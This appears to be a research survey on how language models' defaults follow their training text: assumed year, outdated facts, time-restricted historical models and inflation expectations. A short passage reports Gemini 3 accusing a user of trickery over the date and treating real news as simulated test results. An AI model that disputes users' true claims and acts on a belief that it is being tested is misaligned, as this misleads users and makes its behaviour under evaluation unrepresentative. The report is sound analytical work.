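They also checked whether the official translations caused the shifts between languages. Thirteen shifts had been robust to the choice of test questions, and with new machine translations, twelve of them were still robust and in the same direction. Rewording the questions changed the results more. For example, GPT-3.5 had been 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but this gap vanished with reworded questions. A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

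Inherited national opinion alone doesn't easily explain these results. On the economic axis, switching from English to French moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 4.8 points and GPT-5.2 to the left by 1.7. If both models had absorbed the politics of French-language text, we would expect them to move in the same direction, unless their developers used very different French data. Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't identify a cause, but they conclude that a measured ideology is specific to a particular combination of model, language and questionnaire. A researcher studying the effect of place should therefore vary the country while keeping the language fixed, and vary the language separately.

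### Recall or expectation?

Another weakness of questions about the past is that a model may have already read the answers. If it answers that American growth was strong in 2021, it may have a general expectation of strong growth, or it may be recalling the figures. *Reading or Remembering?* offers a good example of how to separate the two. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether the first official estimate of US GDP growth was above or below 2% at an annual rate.

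They scored the answers by AUC ("area under the curve"). Among all pairs of one strong quarter (above 2%) and one weak quarter, the AUC is the share in which the model gave "above" a higher probability for the strong quarter, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model gives "above" a probability of 70% and 50% for two strong quarters, and 60% and 30% for two weak ones, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

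Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, but a score above 0.5 does not by itself show that a model memorized the outcomes. A version of ChronoGPT whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.64 on all 100 quarters, about half of which fell before its cutoff, and 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards, which its text could not have covered. Strong quarters cluster in certain years, so a vague association between a date and good times can match the outcomes by accident. Such an association can also produce a score well below 0.5, as with a DatedGPT model that scored 0.33 on the 17 quarters after its 2020 cutoff.

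With so few quarters, these scores are imprecise, and the 0.60 could be chance. They still show why 0.5 is the wrong baseline for judging any particular model. Arunkumar and colleagues instead compared the modern models with a series of ChronoGPT versions. For each quarter, they used a version whose training text ended before the figure came out. This series scored 0.48, and six of the seven modern models beat it even after a correction for multiple comparisons, so those six do seem to remember which years had strong growth.

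The same control exposed a flaw in another test, which asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. DatedGPT models that could not have known the answer scored 0.79 on 31 decisions. Compared with a baseline of 0.5, that score would have looked like evidence of memory, so the researchers drew no conclusion from the test.

These associations with dates are a nuisance when checking a forecasting model, but they are part of what a study of inherited defaults needs to measure, and AUC captures only some of it. A model that gives "above" a probability of 90% for every quarter has an AUC of 0.5, even though its forecasts are very optimistic. To detect that optimism, a researcher would have to compare the model's average probability with how often growth exceeded 2%, using quarters after the model's cutoff so that it can't recall the outcomes.

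## What year does a model take it to be?

The current year is one of the simplest defaults to study, because it has a right answer and many other answers depend on it. An assistant that assumes it is 2021 may quote that year's prices, tax thresholds and office-holders unless the user gives a date. Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured the assumed year through grammar and through direct questions, and found that the two measures behave very differently.

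### Two tests

The grammar test uses the unfinished sentence "In [year] there". English speakers continue it with "was" or "were" if the year is over, and usually with "is", "are" or "will" if it isn't. The researchers insert one year after another and record the probability that the model gives each of these five words as the next one. They then compare two totals for each year y:

past(y) = P(was) + P(were)

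present or future(y) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

The verb-tense year is the first year for which the past-tense total is smaller than the combined total for present and future forms. Present and future forms are combined because a sentence that begins "In 2025 there is" could go on to mention an election later that year.

In an invented example, a model's totals are 80% past and 15% present or future for "In 2020 there", 55% and 40% for "In 2021 there", and 35% and 60% for "In 2022 there". Its verb-tense year is 2022. The remaining 5% in each case goes to other words. In the 13 base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the five verbs took more than 90% of the probability on average, so the test leaves out very little.

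The other test is to ask the model directly what year it is. Base models complete ten openings, such as "Today, the year is", and assistants respond to ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The stated year is the average of the model's most probable answers, rounded to a whole year. An average can hide differences between answers, so the study also reports how much the answers vary across the ten prompts and how much probability the model gives them.

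### Verb tense follows the end of the text

The 13 base models had between 1 and 20 billion parameters. On average, their verb-tense year was 0.85 years from their pretraining cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose result was January 2029.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this with the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, which had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models. For a text of N tokens,

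perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(token))

where P(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, as though it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method looks for the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles have the lowest perplexity.

This comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find the effective cutoff for a single source, and old copies of that source can make the cutoff years earlier. On the five older models, which were trained on the Pile and its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the perplexity estimate was six months early. On the eight newer models, it was about four years early on average, while the verb-tense estimate was off by about one year. Verb tense is therefore the better guide to when a model's text ends,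 and perplexity shows which version of a page the model knows best.

The result holds for other wordings. Six other openings produced a similar switch from past to present tense, and so did 12 sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The economy [was/is] strong in [year]."

OLMo 2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also check the verb-tense year against it. They counted how often each verb followed the exact words "In [year] there" in samples of the general web corpus used in the first stage of pretraining and the higher-quality mix used in the second.

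| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year implied by the counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Verb-tense year, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| Verb-tense year, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |

The smaller model's verb-tense year stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage and moved to 2023 or 2024 in the second. Post-training did not move it back.

### The latest year or the commonest?

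OLMo 2's pretraining text mentions 2008 most often in the first stage and 2010 in the second. The models switch to the present tense more than ten years after those dates, so the year they treat as the present, at least in grammar, follows the latest text rather than the most frequently mentioned year.

This makes sense because the test compares verb forms within a single year, so the total number of documents about that year doesn't matter. Writers before and during 2008 used "will" or "is" for it, and writers since then have used "was". A corpus that runs to 2023 contains 15 years of text written after 2008. The present and future forms become as common as the past tense only for years near the end of the corpus. When a corpus ends, people have had little time to write about its last full year in the past tense, which probably also explains why eight of the 13 models were a year or two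 early and only one was late.

The verb-tense year is therefore little help in estimating P(era | question), the weight that a model gives each era when a question has no clue to the date. The year a model states should reflect that weight more closely, but before post-training it was unstable across prompts. At the end of pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger one averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. Both gave their chosen answers a probability of only about 6%. Such answers might well come from a model that spreads its expectations over many years of text, or from one that has learned nothing definite about the current date.

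After the first step of post-training, both models consistently answered 2023, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%. That year was both the latest and the most common in the post-training examples, so either could explain the answer. Van Adrichem and colleagues then post-trained the smaller model again on examples in which they had shifted every year by a fixed number. Each time, the model's answer shifted by the same number, to within a year. For instance, when they moved the years back by 15, the model answered 2008.

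They also post-trained a version without the examples that contained a number of 1,000 or more, about a quarter of the data, so that it saw no explicit years at this stage. The only year this model gave was 2021, with a probability of 19%. That is near the end of the pretraining text and far from 2008 or 2010. The remaining examples may still have hinted at their date, perhaps by mentioning recent products, but the result suggests that the model had already learned roughly when the pretraining text ended, and that learning to follow instructions was enough for it to answer accordingly.

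This evidence counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a model's assumed date falls in the period with the most training text. Post-training can also change the year a model states to almost any other.

### A recent date with older facts

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked models the questions without specifying a date and compared the replies with the correct answers for every year. The replies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022, best matched the answers for 2019.

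They scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. The largest Llama 2 scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when they compared each reply with the answer from whichever year matched it best. Choosing the best of 24 years inflates the second score somewhat, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the model's wrong answers had once been right. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* that models' knowledge leans towards the past.

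The two findings are compatible because both patterns can occur in the same model. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Winter Olympics. The base models gave the up-to-date answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but outdated one to 81%. The same models had verb-tense years of 2023 and 2024. A model can thus use the present tense for 2023 and still name PyeongChang, the 2018 host, as the latest host of the Winter Olympics.

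The number of documents that support each answer probably explains the difference. PyeongChang was the latest host for four years, whereas Beijing had been the latest for less than two when OLMo 2's text ended. The mixture equation therefore works better for changing facts than for verb tense. The longer people have repeated a statement, the more likely a model is to give it as the answer. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that recent facts appear too rarely in the training text, but they couldn't check because they didn't have Llama 2's corpus.

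A model has often learned the newer fact already. When Zhao and colleagues added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples, Llama 2's score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, and no mention of a date, raised the score to 27.9. The test questions came from other Wikipedia pages, and scores improved no more on those that resembled the training questions than on the rest. The model had apparently learned which period to answer from, not just a set of new facts.

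Fine-tuning could also move the default into the past. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers from 2010, its score for that year rose to 2.8 times the original. They tuned models to six different years and scored each on its own year. The 2019 model scored highest, and the 2010 and 2015 models both scored higher than the 2022 model. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a general question set unrelated to dates, pulled the model towards 2017, perhaps because much of the set's information comes from around then. Developers could therefore change a model's default period by accident if they reuse an old dataset in post-training.

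*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) covers only cases in which a model can produce the newer fact but gives the older one by default. Putting a date at the start of the prompt made the model give the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases.

### Attempts to change the assumed year

Some developers tell their assistants the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with the line "The current year is [target year]" for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of the smaller OLMo 2 whose post-training had included a similar line. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but the verb-tense year matched in only 1.7%. Whatever the prompt, the verb-tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only targets in that range. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model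 said it was 1988 but still used the past tense for 2005. Without such a line in post-training, the stated year matched in 50.7% of cases and the verb-tense year in 1.4%.

Other models gave more mixed results. The largest Qwen 3.5 model in the study, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stated the right year every time and shifted its verb tense correctly in 53.3% of cases, the study's best result for verb tense. The 9-billion-parameter version also stated the right year every time, but shifted its verb tense correctly in only 1.1% of cases. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 shifted its verb tense correctly more often than it stated the right year (39.9% against 23.1%). Size doesn't reliably predict success. The problem may be smaller in the leading commercial models, which are more capable than any in the study.

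Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the model itself. One was the post-training on shifted years described above. The other was weight editing, which directly alters a small part of a model's parameters to change a particular association. One edit targeted the sentence "The current year is", and another targeted the links between years and verb tenses. The table shows what happened for two of the eight target years:

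| Method | Target 1988: stated year | Target 1988: verb-tense year | Target 2041: stated year | Target 2041: verb-tense year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with matching post-training | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Post-training on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Editing the verb-tense links | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

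Each edit worked well on its own target and hardly affected the other measure. Post-training on shifted years brought both years to within a year of the target for 2029 and 2041, so Van Adrichem and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that no method moves both together. Developers usually need to move a model forward by a few years, but shifting every year in the examples isn't a practical way to do it because it also gives past events the wrong dates.

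The same method failed for 1988, 2005 and 2008, where the verb-tense year stayed at 2020. This is probably because the pretraining text contains many past-tense sentences about 2005 and very few sentences about 2035, so the model has much less to unlearn when the target is in the future. The method also failed for 2223, perhaps because that year is too far from anything in the pretraining text.

#### What the internal analysis found

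A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer updates an internal state, a list of numbers, for every token. In the larger OLMo 2, van Adrichem and colleagues searched these states for a single direction, meaning a combination of the numbers, that controls the verb tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied the value along that direction from one prompt's state to the other's. If the value came from a prompt about 2050, the model should continue "In 1960, there" with a future verb.

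A direction that works this way exists at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Randomly chosen directions gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share of cases where the tense wasn't supposed to change. Copying the value from a year-like number in an arithmetic problem succeeded more than 90% of the time in some early layers but stopped working in later ones. The model therefore seems to detect first that a number looks like a year, and only later whether it refers to one.

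The stated year had no such consistent location. Van Adrichem and colleagues switched off parts of the model while it answered four versions of the question, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". Which parts mattered depended on the wording, and the most influential token was often the first one, even when it had nothing to do with time. When they ran the same kind of test on verb tense, the year itself mattered most. This difference helps explain why the two assumed years respond to different interventions, although the analysis covers only one model.

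### Assistants that dispute the date

Some assistants have contradicted users about the date. In May 2025, a user received an answer from AI Overviews, Google's generated search answers, that gave the year as 2024. Android Authority (2025) reproduced the error, and Google later corrected it.

A better-documented case involves Google's Gemini 3, released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access and told the model that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, which had pretraining data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection, accused him of trickery. Once it had access to current information, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as describing "a massive case of temporal shock".

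The problem persisted three months later, even when the model had the date and a search tool. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post, quotes from the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering. In one example, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence that it was in a test. It described real news about the American vice president as simulated search results. Asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the user wanted a forecast or fiction.

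This resembles the behavior of OLMo 2, which could repeat the date in its prompt and still treat later years as it had before. But nobody outside Google can tell whether the cause is the same. Post-training might have made Gemini 3 more likely to question unusual claims, and one reader of the blog post suggested that this was a side effect of training it to resist malicious instructions. The practical harm was limited because the final answers were nearly always reasonable, but the model used much of its reasoning to determine whether the present was real.

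## What does a model believe when it has read only one period?

Every model in the previous section was trained on text from many decades, so researchers could only infer which years had shaped an answer. With a time-restricted model, they choose the years, so the test is more direct. But the chosen period may cover two centuries, some later text usually gets in, and post-training often uses modern models.

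### How researchers build them

The developers collect documents with known dates, discard those dated after the cutoff and pretrain a new model on the rest. They train from scratch because a modern model's knowledge of later events can't be removed, and no prompt fully keeps it out of the model's answers, as Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs*.

Talkie-1930 was the largest single-period model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) knew of when they released it in *Introducing talkie*. Its training text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. The text for TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present in *A Language Model from 1913*, stops just before the First World War. Göttlich's team at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B with five different cutoffs, which daily.dev lists. In *Chronologically Consistent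 Large Language Models*, finance researchers He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT to test stock forecasts without hindsight.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings | End of 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
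| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books, repeated about 2.6 times | 1913 |
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, then 65 billion from 2000 to 2024 | Every year from 1999 to 2024 |

He et al. trained the 1999 version of ChronoGPT first, then continued training the same model on later text, saving a copy for each year. The 26 versions are therefore not separate experiments. They also began adding Common Crawl pages in 2013, so a change in the models' answers around that year could come from the new source.

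### What the models answer

The best-known outputs come from single conversations. When asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie-1930 answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that the model also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named two possible flashpoints, one between China and Japan and the other between Italy and Yugoslavia.

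Talkie described the Europe of 2026 as having a billion people, iron railways, cheap books and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. This answer seems to extend the middle of the nineteenth century rather than the last years of the training text. Ten days was close to the record for an Atlantic crossing in 1850, but the liner *Bremen* had crossed in under five days in 1929.

In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking Talkie "what year is it?" 100 times and getting a median answer of around 1860. When he asked who the American president was, one reply named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and another named James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him.

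The mixture equation would predict these answers if the model drew on its whole corpus when a question gives no date. Post-training could explain them equally well. Levine and colleagues tuned Talkie on etiquette and letter-writing manuals, including one from 1859, and Breen thinks these moved its conversational style towards the late Victorian parlour. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the years in post-training examples can determine the year a model states. Putting Breen's question to Talkie's base model would help to separate the two explanations.

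Ranke-4B's developers report that the version trained on text up to 1913 answers a question about the gravest dangers to peace with tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions. Talkie, whose training text covers the First World War, predicted peace. The comparison can't show that text about the war caused this difference, because the two models also differ in size, other training text and post-training, and they were asked different questions.

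The Zurich team also proposes using Ranke-4B to study views on gender roles and empire. Göttlich and colleagues say that time-restricted models reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than modern models prompted to do so. SourceForge's *History LLMs* lists sample dialogues as illustrations, which can show that a model expresses an attitude but not how often it does.

The test of TypewriterLM's answers about technology was also exploratory. Luo and colleagues asked it once to define each of nine words whose use changed with industrialisation. It defined a train as a line of carriages behind a locomotive, and even a wheel as something a locomotive turns. But it defined a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle, and "matches" as the act of matching. The mix of older and newer senses fits a corpus that runs from 1700 to 1913.

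ChronoGPT offers more systematic evidence, because every yearly version receives the same prompts and returns its most probable answer. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) gave the post-trained versions six unfinished sentences about major events. In the sentence about the global economy in 2008, every version up to 2007 wrote "market" instead of the correct word, "crisis". For the shock of 2020, 14 of the 21 versions whose text ended before that year gave "Asian flu", which could mean the 1957 pandemic or, as a nickname, the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Both are earlier shocks. For the 2022 milestone, the release of ChatGPT, earlier versions gave answers such as "Chatbot" and "The Turing Test".

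A similar test on presidents is harder to interpret. All the versions from 2001 to 2009 gave George W. Bush as the president elected in 2016. The prompt listed the three previous presidents, including Bush, so this may not show a strong pull towards the incumbent of those years.

A model could produce any of these completions without an inherited prior, because the test shows only what the model substitutes for events it has not read about.

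Researchers have also measured how surprising the future is to these models. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated, for each one,

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A higher figure means that the text was harder for the model to predict. For Talkie, the figure rose after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for those after it. For a 100-character description, that difference makes the text about 100 trillion times less probable. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to 1.60. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data probably covered nearly all the events, stayed roughly flat across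 the decades.

The rise is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work. It is weaker evidence about expectations, because it could come from unexpected events or from unfamiliar words in their descriptions. For a 1930 model, a report of a satellite launch would contain both.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained small models of the same design on classical Chinese corpora with different end dates, then measured their surprise at court annals relative to a modern model's. For the model trained on text up to 1840, relative surprise was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Adding later court records to the corpus reduced this ratio to 1.16. The results with and without these records diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. Changing the text therefore changed the model's familiarity with events in the expected period, not its forecasts.

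### Novels from seven decades

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) compares social roles across seven decades using fine-tuned models. The researchers collected 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019, a corpus they call BookPAGE, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each of three modern models on each decade's novels. The copies are not time-restricted, since the models had already learned from modern text and possibly from many of the same books.

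Each copy then completed a set of sentences 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into categories. One sentence began "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". The results for Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, were:

| Decade of the novels | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO is a woman | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
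| CEO is a man | 60% | 50% | 62% | 62% | 36% | 36% | 42% |

The rise from 8% to 22% (4 answers to 11) could be partly chance. Madhusudan and colleagues report consistent trends in the other two models, which makes the rise more credible.

They attribute such biases mainly to the novels, but their own figures suggest a larger role for the modern pretraining. Averaged over all seven decades, women made up 10% of the CEO answers from Llama, 22% from Mixtral and 26% from Gemini, a spread nearly as wide as the one between decades. The role of CEO didn't occur in the 1950s novels, so the copy tuned on them must have drawn on more general associations between men, women and work, or on what it had learned before that tuning.

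Other trends are also open to question. Asked to complete a sentence about a mathematician, the 1950s copy of Llama described a Black person in 28% of its answers and the 2010s copy in 6%. For a sentence about someone defacing a monument, the share of answers mentioning Islam rose from 26% in the copy trained on 1990s novels to 38% in the copy trained on 2000s novels. Madhusudan and colleagues link this rise to the September 11 attacks, but the share was already 36% in the 1980s copy.

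BookPAGE shows that a modest amount of fiction from one decade can shift a modern model's default answers. It is weaker evidence of what a model would learn from that decade's writing alone.

### Later text and modern instructions

Levine and colleagues used a classifier to filter anachronistic documents out of Talkie-1930's training text, but some material from after 1930 remained, and the finished model has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its doubts about a second world war therefore contradict facts in its training text, and cannot be treated as a forecast based only on what was known by 1930.

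Later writing can get into training text meant to cover only one period through wrong catalogue dates, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues traced leaks in TypewriterLM to periodicals that the catalogue dated by their first issue. A congressional journal that began in 1789 was the likely source of an early version's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A series on American mineral resources, begun in 1882, was probably the source of information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

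Liu faced a harder problem, because the Chinese collections gave no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, except for scattered material that was far too late. Liu then used a modern language model to date the books from their titles and opening words, but a later check still found at least four books from after 1840.

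Göttlich described the precautions for Ranke-4B in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). The team drops documents with doubtful dates, uses the latest date when a document has several, and checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

Direct questions reveal few leaks of knowledge from after a model's cutoff. None of the ChronoGPT versions correctly completed a sentence about an event after its cutoff, although they got 76 of 80 right for earlier events. On 1,744 questions from Luo and colleagues, the post-trained Talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of later events and only 53.3% of earlier ones under lenient marking. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of about 20% of earlier events, so a low leakage rate partly reflects weak recall. Luo and colleagues also note that later social values could leak in and would be much harder to detect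 than dates and names.

Post-training can introduce modern influences even if the pretraining text contains none. After tuning Talkie on historical manuals, Levine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it towards the ones that scored higher. Finally, they trained it on artificial conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller version wrote in listicles after this process. The careful balance of Talkie's answer about war could come from this stage as easily as from its 1930-era pretraining text.

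Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They accepted a response as a training example only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from minor variations and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 responses, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those examples then wrote questions for nearly 288,000 more.

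He and colleagues instruction-tuned every yearly version of ChronoGPT on the same set of about 425,000 examples, after GPT-4.1 had screened out any that depended on knowledge from after 1999. Using one screened set prevents leakage but may also make the versions more alike. In a stock-trading test, the version with the most recent permissible text had a smaller advantage over the others than in the earlier study of the base models. He and colleagues suggest that the shared instructions diluted what each version had learned from its own period, but they did not test this, for example by tuning each version on instructions from its own time. If they are right, comparisons between the post-trained versions understate the effect of the period, and the base models would be better subjects despite their erratic answers.

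### What the restriction costs

Old text is scarce, and much of it comes from imperfect scans. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would expose the model to knowledge from outside its period.

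To measure Talkie's overall loss in performance, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but trained it on web text from FineWeb. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. They suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

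Models trained on old prose also score lower on modern tests partly because of the tests' writing style. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that required modern knowledge and rewrote 2,048 of the others in an older style. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model from Alibaba, fell from 66% to 54%. The modern model was still well ahead, so style explains only part of the difference.

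*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (July 2026) concludes that, for recent cutoffs, most of the loss in performance comes from small models and too little text, not from the time restriction itself. Its largest model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3, an unrestricted model of about the same size. Its gap with Gemma 3 was small on questions about everyday physical tasks (78.9% against 80.0%) but large on the easier of two sets of school science questions (54.4% against 81.8%).

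These figures describe the version whose text ends in December 2024, so the cutoff excluded very little text. They show that training on web text in date order can produce a reasonably capable model, but not how much worse a model performs when decades of text are missing. Talkie and its twin are better evidence for that.

The ranking of models also depends on the task. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about the years 1831 to 1930. They found that models pretrained only on historical text ranked first when scored by the probability they gave to answers, but did worse than commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

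### Archives or populations?

Even with perfect dates and no modern instructions, a model would learn only from what people wrote, kept and digitised. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that such models therefore represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation shape those archives. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that distinguishes claims about texts, about discourse and about populations.

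Suppose, as an invented example, that TypewriterLM nearly always describes an engineer as a man. The safest conclusion is that the books in its corpus do so. A broader claim, about discourse, would be that educated writers in English treated engineering as men's work. The model alone can't support a claim about the population, such as that most people in 1913 held this view.

The models' training text and answers support the objection. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. When Breen asked Talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home, the people described in its answers were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and included physicians, journalists and gentlemen. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) likewise warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from a past population, because surviving text overrepresents literate people with ties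 to institutions.

The builders can reply that they make a more modest claim, about discourse. The Ranke-4B project describes its models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their time. That reply is fair if they keep to it. But Göttlich and colleagues also hope to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs further into the past, which requires evidence about people who left no books.

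The objection matters little to the question of what a model inherits from its text, since the archive is that text. It matters more when researchers use a model's answers as a substitute for a survey. Modern opinion polling began in the mid-1930s, before the last two Ranke-4B cutoffs, so its developers could check the 1939 and 1946 versions against what people told pollsters at the time.

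## Do models' economic expectations follow the period they were trained on?

Inflation is a good subject for comparing models with people. Central banks have surveyed households about it for decades, official statistics show how prices changed, and the surge that began in 2021 was a sharp change from the stable inflation of the years before. If a model's expectations reflect the conditions of its training period, a model whose training text ended just before the surge should underestimate it.

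### A household survey with and without price data

In December 2025 three Bank of England economists, Anesti, Hill and Joseph, reported such a test in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of September 2021, and the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey, a quarterly poll of British households. The prompts described about 3,800 people who had taken the survey in February 2023, by traits such as age, income, housing and region. The model had to answer as each person and say how prices had changed over the last 12 months, choosing from the survey's answers, listed in random order.

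One version of the prompt also included recent price rises of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafés, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The other version included no prices, so the model relied on its default.

The results depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A temperature of T changes an option's probability p to a number proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near zero the model always picks the most probable option, and above 1 the less probable options become more likely. In the toy corpus, where eras of 2%, 4% and 8% inflation have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the same trained model gives an average answer of 2% at temperature zero and 3.0% at a temperature of 1. At 1.5 the shares become roughly 59%, 25% and 16%, and the average rises to 3.5%.

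Anesti and colleagues tried seven settings on an earlier round of the survey and found that 1.5 came closest to the average and spread of the human answers. These are the average answers at that setting for February 2023:

| Inflation rate | Model without price data | Model with price data | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 2.7% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| One year ahead | 3.5% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
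| Two years ahead | 3.5% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Five years ahead | 3.3% | 5.4% | 3.9% |

Without price data, the model's estimate of past inflation was 2.68%, close to the British average of 2.6% between January 1989 and September 2021. The true figure for February 2023 was 9.2%. With price data, the model's estimate rose to 9.39%. At temperature zero, the estimates were 3.18% without price data and 10.76% with it.

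The mixture equation would predict this match with the long-run average, but the match is weak evidence for it. Changing the temperature alone moves the answer by half a point, and the model's expectations for future years were all above 3%. Other explanations would also produce a similar number. For example, households tend to overestimate inflation, so a model that assumed inflation was at the Bank's 2% target and imitated a typical household might well answer 2.7%.

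The answers given with price data are a better test of an inherited prior, because the model and the survey respondents then have similar evidence about the present. A strong prior from the calm decades should have made GPT-3.5 predict that inflation would fall back quickly. Instead it predicted 5.6% inflation two years ahead, while the respondents expected 3.8%. Four numbers in the prompt were enough to outweigh whatever the model had absorbed from those decades.

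The model may still have reasoned poorly about the numbers. An extra percentage point of inflation in food and restaurants raised its answer by 0.68 points, four times what their 17% share of household spending would justify. Anesti and colleagues conclude that it has no consistent model of consumer prices, so it is hard to tell what its long-run forecasts reflect.

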